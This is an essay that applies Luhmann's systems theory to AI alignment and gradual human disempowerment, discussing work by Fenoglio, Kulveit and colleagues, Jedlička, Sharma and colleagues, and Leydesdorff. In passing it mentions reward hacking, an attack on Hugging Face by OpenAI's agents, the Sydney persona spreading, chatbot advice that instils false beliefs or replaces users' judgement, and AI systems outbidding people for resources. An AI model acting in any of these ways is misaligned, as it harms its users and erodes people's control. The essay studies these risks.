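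In this theory, minds and society are closed to each other. Only words can enter a conversation, not thoughts, and a sentence can't put a thought directly in someone's head. But minds and society depend on each other through what Luhmann called structural coupling, a regular point of contact where events in one system set off events in another. Language couples minds to society, and a contract couples the law to the economy because it creates both legal duties and payments.

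The idea of closure came from biology. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "autopoiesis" for the way living systems produce their own parts. A cell makes the proteins and membrane that keep it going, unlike a car factory, which makes cars rather than parts of itself. In the 1980s, Luhmann applied this idea to society, arguing that communications produce more communications, as when a court ruling cites earlier rulings. *Luhmann Reconsidered* (Leydesdorff, 2009) argues that this borrowing was Luhmann's most important contribution but that he took the biology too far. A membrane is a fixed barrier, but people can always go back over a message and discuss what it said and what it meant.

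Luhmann also thought that modern society had divided into systems, none of which was in charge of the others. Each system works with a single distinction, or code. The economy's code is payment or non-payment, the law's is legal or illegal, and science's is true or false. Procedures such as trials and experiments determine how people apply each code.

### One piece of medical advice

Suppose a chatbot tells a man he can safely take a herbal remedy with his blood thinners, and he ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

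| System | Question | What might follow |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Who pays? | The hospital sends a bill, and an insurer raises the chatbot company's premium |
| Law | Was it legal? | The man sues, and a court considers whether the company owed him a duty of care |
| Science | Is it true? | A doctor publishes the case, and researchers test the combination |

These answers may conflict. Researchers may find that the advice was false, a court may find that the company had warned its users adequately, and subscriptions may rise throughout. An explanation that works in one system may fail in another. A faithful account of how the model produced the advice would interest researchers, but Keenan and Sokol note that an explanation is not a legal remedy. In court, each side also has a reason to choose the explanation that helps its case.

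Keenan and Sokol's main case is healthcare. Doctors who used Sepsis Watch, a model that predicts sepsis, wanted to know what caused its predictions. Nobody could interpret the model, so its developers concentrated on showing that it worked within the hospital's existing relationships. Doctors likewise trust blood tests without checking how the machine works, because a manufacturer, a certifying body and a technician answer for it. Keenan and Sokol conclude that designers should study who is responsible for what in an organisation before adding an AI tool to it. This is sound advice, though a designer could probably learn who is responsible for what by observing a ward for a week.

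### Communication without understanding

The sociologist Elena Esposito extended Luhmann's theory to algorithms with the concept of "artificial communication". If understanding happens on the receiver's side, the sender doesn't need to understand anything. A person must be able to interpret a chatbot's reply and build on it, and the reply must be neither random nor fully predictable, since a reader learns nothing from a reply she could have written in advance.

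Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies Luhmann's theory to language models. He argues that their outputs circulate in communication, but only people judge whether an output is correct, answer for its consequences, and give it standing by taking it up. Luhmann's theory describes how communication continues but not which communications are justified, so Fenoglio borrows an account of commitments and reasons from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Keenan and Sokol hold the stricter view that a machine can only simulate communication.

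Fenoglio concludes that alignment is "constraint engineering within human institutions", not an attempt to bring a machine's goals into line with ours. In his view, language models have no goals, but reward hacking is still a real fault, just as metal fatigue is in an aircraft, which has no goals either. He worries that researchers who look for intentions inside the machine will neglect the institutions around it.

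Fenoglio's account is mostly vocabulary by the grades used so far. He states that his conditions hold however capable a model becomes, and that no behaviour could show that a model had met the standard for taking part in human norms. His account helps to settle who is responsible, but it doesn't help anyone predict what an AI system will do. He argues that messages between machines don't count as communication if no person ever takes them up, though he allows that they may have effects. He describes the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as unsupervised execution of a goal that people had set. That description assigns responsibility correctly, but a security team has to anticipate the same attack however it is described.

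### From Luhmann to alignment

Luhmann's premises support an argument about AI alignment:

1. Society consists of communications, so its behaviour is not the sum of what people want.
2. What a person wants affects the economy, the law or science only when someone expresses it in that system's terms, for example as a payment or a lawsuit.
3. No set of individual preferences is therefore the objective that society pursues.
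4. An AI system that serves its user helps that person act within these systems, and it spreads if people pay for it.
5. AI systems aligned with every user may therefore fit the economy's logic better than they fit human interests.

A job market shows how the conclusion could come true. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, each worth £1,000 to whoever gets it, and an AI assistant that improves applications costs £50. With no assistants, everyone has a 10% chance. If only one person uses an assistant, their chance rises to 30%, which is worth an extra £200. If everyone else uses one, a person without it has a 2% chance, so buying it is worth £80 to them. Both gains exceed the £50 price, so everyone buys an assistant and everyone's chance returns to 10%. The applicants are £5,000 poorer in total, although every assistant did what its user wanted.

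Game theorists can explain this as a prisoner's dilemma without defining society in a way that excludes people. The conclusion is therefore better supported than the first premise.

It is not true in every market, though. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, competitive markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. One condition is that people's choices don't harm others except through market prices. The job applicants break this condition, because each purchase lowers everyone else's chances. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) examines what happens when AI also affects people's preferences. The ordinary theorem applies if AI systems are only tools and the usual assumptions hold, but it needs extra conditions if the systems choose on people's behalf or influence what people come to want.

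The third premise is also easy to misuse as a reason not to judge society. Even if society has no objective, people can judge it by how well it serves them. A river has no objective either, but engineers can build flood defences to protect the people who live beside it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument, calling a social system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They argue that today's economies, cultures and states are fairly well aligned, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, the systems may drift away from what people want, even if every AI system follows its instructions and none seeks power.

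Wages give people money they can use to influence what companies produce. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of that income. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions may lose to faster competitors that don't. People may also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the change. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but decide less and less of what the economy does. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy.

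Ideas have always needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney spread through a positive feedback loop, as OpenAI's goblins did, but Sydney's loop included the public.

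States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which can give its citizens less attention. Suppose a bad school policy makes workers 10% less productive. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing their work loses 8% of its revenue. If that share falls to 10%, the same policy costs it only 1%. Replacing police officers with AI would also remove people who might refuse an order.

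These changes can reinforce each other. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on AI authority, taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan.

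All this would count as loss of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because people could no longer reliably achieve their goals. But Kulveit and colleagues think people keep these systems aligned by taking part in them, whereas in Luhmann's theory people were never inside the systems.

### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like this one leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, in which each loss of influence leads to the next, treat technology as the main cause of social change, and show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. He blames this partly on their use of systems thinking, which sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and people's ability to act.

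He also points out that people react to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. The expectation of very powerful AI could therefore cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before any such system exists.

The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but mainly to explain that it might fail because pressure in one system spreads to the others and those who resist lose to those who don't. The outcome depends on whether resistance is stronger than drift, and for how long. Suppose drift increases the influence people have lost by 20% each year, while resistance reduces it by 30% multiplied by the share of influence they still have.

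| Influence already lost | Added by drift | Removed by resistance | Yearly change in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 27% | −7% |
| 33% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 15% | +5% |

Under these made-up numbers, people regain influence if they have lost less than a third of it and keep losing it if they have lost more. Jedlička would then be right about the early years and Kulveit and colleagues about the later ones. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points as an open research question, and neither paper estimates the strength of drift or resistance.

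### Attempts to measure the drift

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measurements, including AI's share of national income, the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. None of these is enough alone, because a company might, for example, let AI make most of its decisions and serve its customers better as a result. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly, even within military AI. With such a framework, researchers could look for gradual disempowerment in data collected over many years.

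*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally defines disempowerment for one person who takes advice from an AI. The index is the value the person could have achieved without the adviser, minus the value they can expect as they keep taking its advice, both judged by their original goals. If someone could have reached 70 alone but can now expect only 60, the index is 10. A good adviser can make the index negative. The model covers people whose goals stay the same while their power to pursue them shrinks. It leaves changes in goals, which was Bob's problem, for later work.

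*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of real data. It used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on whether they could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. In one pattern, users asked Claude exactly what to write in romantic messages and when to send them, then seemed to send the messages almost unchanged. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

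The most common severe problem was severe potential for false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who submits ratings may have changed. The moderate and severe cases also got more thumbs-up ratings than average, which suggests that training on such ratings could make the problem worse.

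The study measures something different from what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, although Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers. In the study, someone with accurate beliefs who acts on her own values counts as empowered, even if she has lost her job and her vote no longer matters. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the larger scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more structural and permanent. They suggest the two could be linked, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone, and if those teams' work no longer reflects human values, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values.

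The claim about states would be easier to test. Researchers could compare regions where AI profits replace income tax at different speeds and check whether public services and policies become less responsive to voters where the change is faster. If they don't, that would be evidence against the comparison with oil states.

### People, responsibility and evidence

The most common objection to Luhmann's theory is that it leaves people out. Keenan and Sokol report that one scholar called the theory a fourth insult to human pride, after those of Copernicus, Darwin and Freud. They suggest that placing people outside society might, paradoxically, help identify the decisions that people should keep for themselves. But the theory can't explain why people should keep them, because it doesn't treat human interests as the standard.

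Responsibility is also hard to assign. If the communications about the blood-thinning tablets belong to the economy, the law and science, no person in the story seems to be their author. A court can still hold the company liable, but the theory only describes this as the law applying its code and does not address whether the court was right. Fenoglio added Brandom's philosophy to fill this gap, and Keenan and Sokol leave responsibility with the doctors and officials who already hold it.

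The most serious problem with Luhmann's work as a scientific theory is that few of its claims are measurable. Leydesdorff recalls a story in which Karl Popper described a child to the psychoanalyst Alfred Adler, who explained the case at once without having seen the child and said he knew from his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that with this new case it was presumably thousand-and-one-fold. Luhmann's theory can explain any event as easily, because a theorist can always describe the event as a communication in some system. In Luhmann's later work, even "observation" meant only drawing a distinction and naming one side of it, which requires no measurement.

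### Measuring communications

Leydesdorff wanted to keep the theory. He reasoned that if society consists of communications, researchers can count them and apply Shannon's mathematics. He tried this with citations among 13 chemistry journals in *The Production of Probabilistic Entropy in Structure/Action Contingency Relations* (1995).

He calculated the mutual information between the citing journal and the cited one, which is how much knowing one helps in guessing the other. It was 964 millibits (thousandths of a bit) in 1984 and rose slightly in 1985. He then used the 1984 data to predict the rise in three ways. The first treated all the journals separately, the second sorted the cited journals into inorganic, organic and physical chemistry, and the third sorted the citing journals as well.

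| Cited side | Citing side | Actual rise (millibits) | Predicted rise | Predicted as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 journals | 13 journals | 8.31 | 5.56 | 67% |
| 3 groups | 13 journals | 5.48 | 5.06 | 92% |
| 3 groups | 3 groups | 3.10 | 3.69 | 119% |

The prediction was best when the cited journals formed groups and the citing journals acted separately. Leydesdorff took this to mean that the cited literature has a structure, while each journal acts on its own within it. He could test the idea without asking chemists what they were thinking, as Luhmann's separation of minds from communications would suggest.

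He called the model crude, and the evidence is thin. The rise in the best case was less than 1% of the total, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. He used only one pair of years and didn't compare his three groups with other ways of sorting the journals. The result also has no bearing on whether science runs on a code of true and false. In 2009 he proposed looking for such codes as the main dimensions, or eigenvectors, of networks of words and messages.

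The same mathematics could help measure the drift that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Suppose researchers record whether most citizens support each of several hundred proposals and whether the government adopts it. If half the proposals have majority support, the government adopts half, and its decision matches majority opinion 80% of the time, the mutual information between them is 0.28 bits per proposal. At 60% it is 0.03 bits, and at 50% it is zero. A steady fall over several decades would suggest that policy was becoming less closely related to public opinion.

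A government that did the opposite of what people wanted 80% of the time would also score 0.28 bits, so researchers would have to report the rate of agreement as well. A high score could also mean that the government, or its AI systems, had shaped what people wanted. Researchers could look for this by comparing how well this year's opinions predict next year's policies with how well this year's policies predict next year's opinions.
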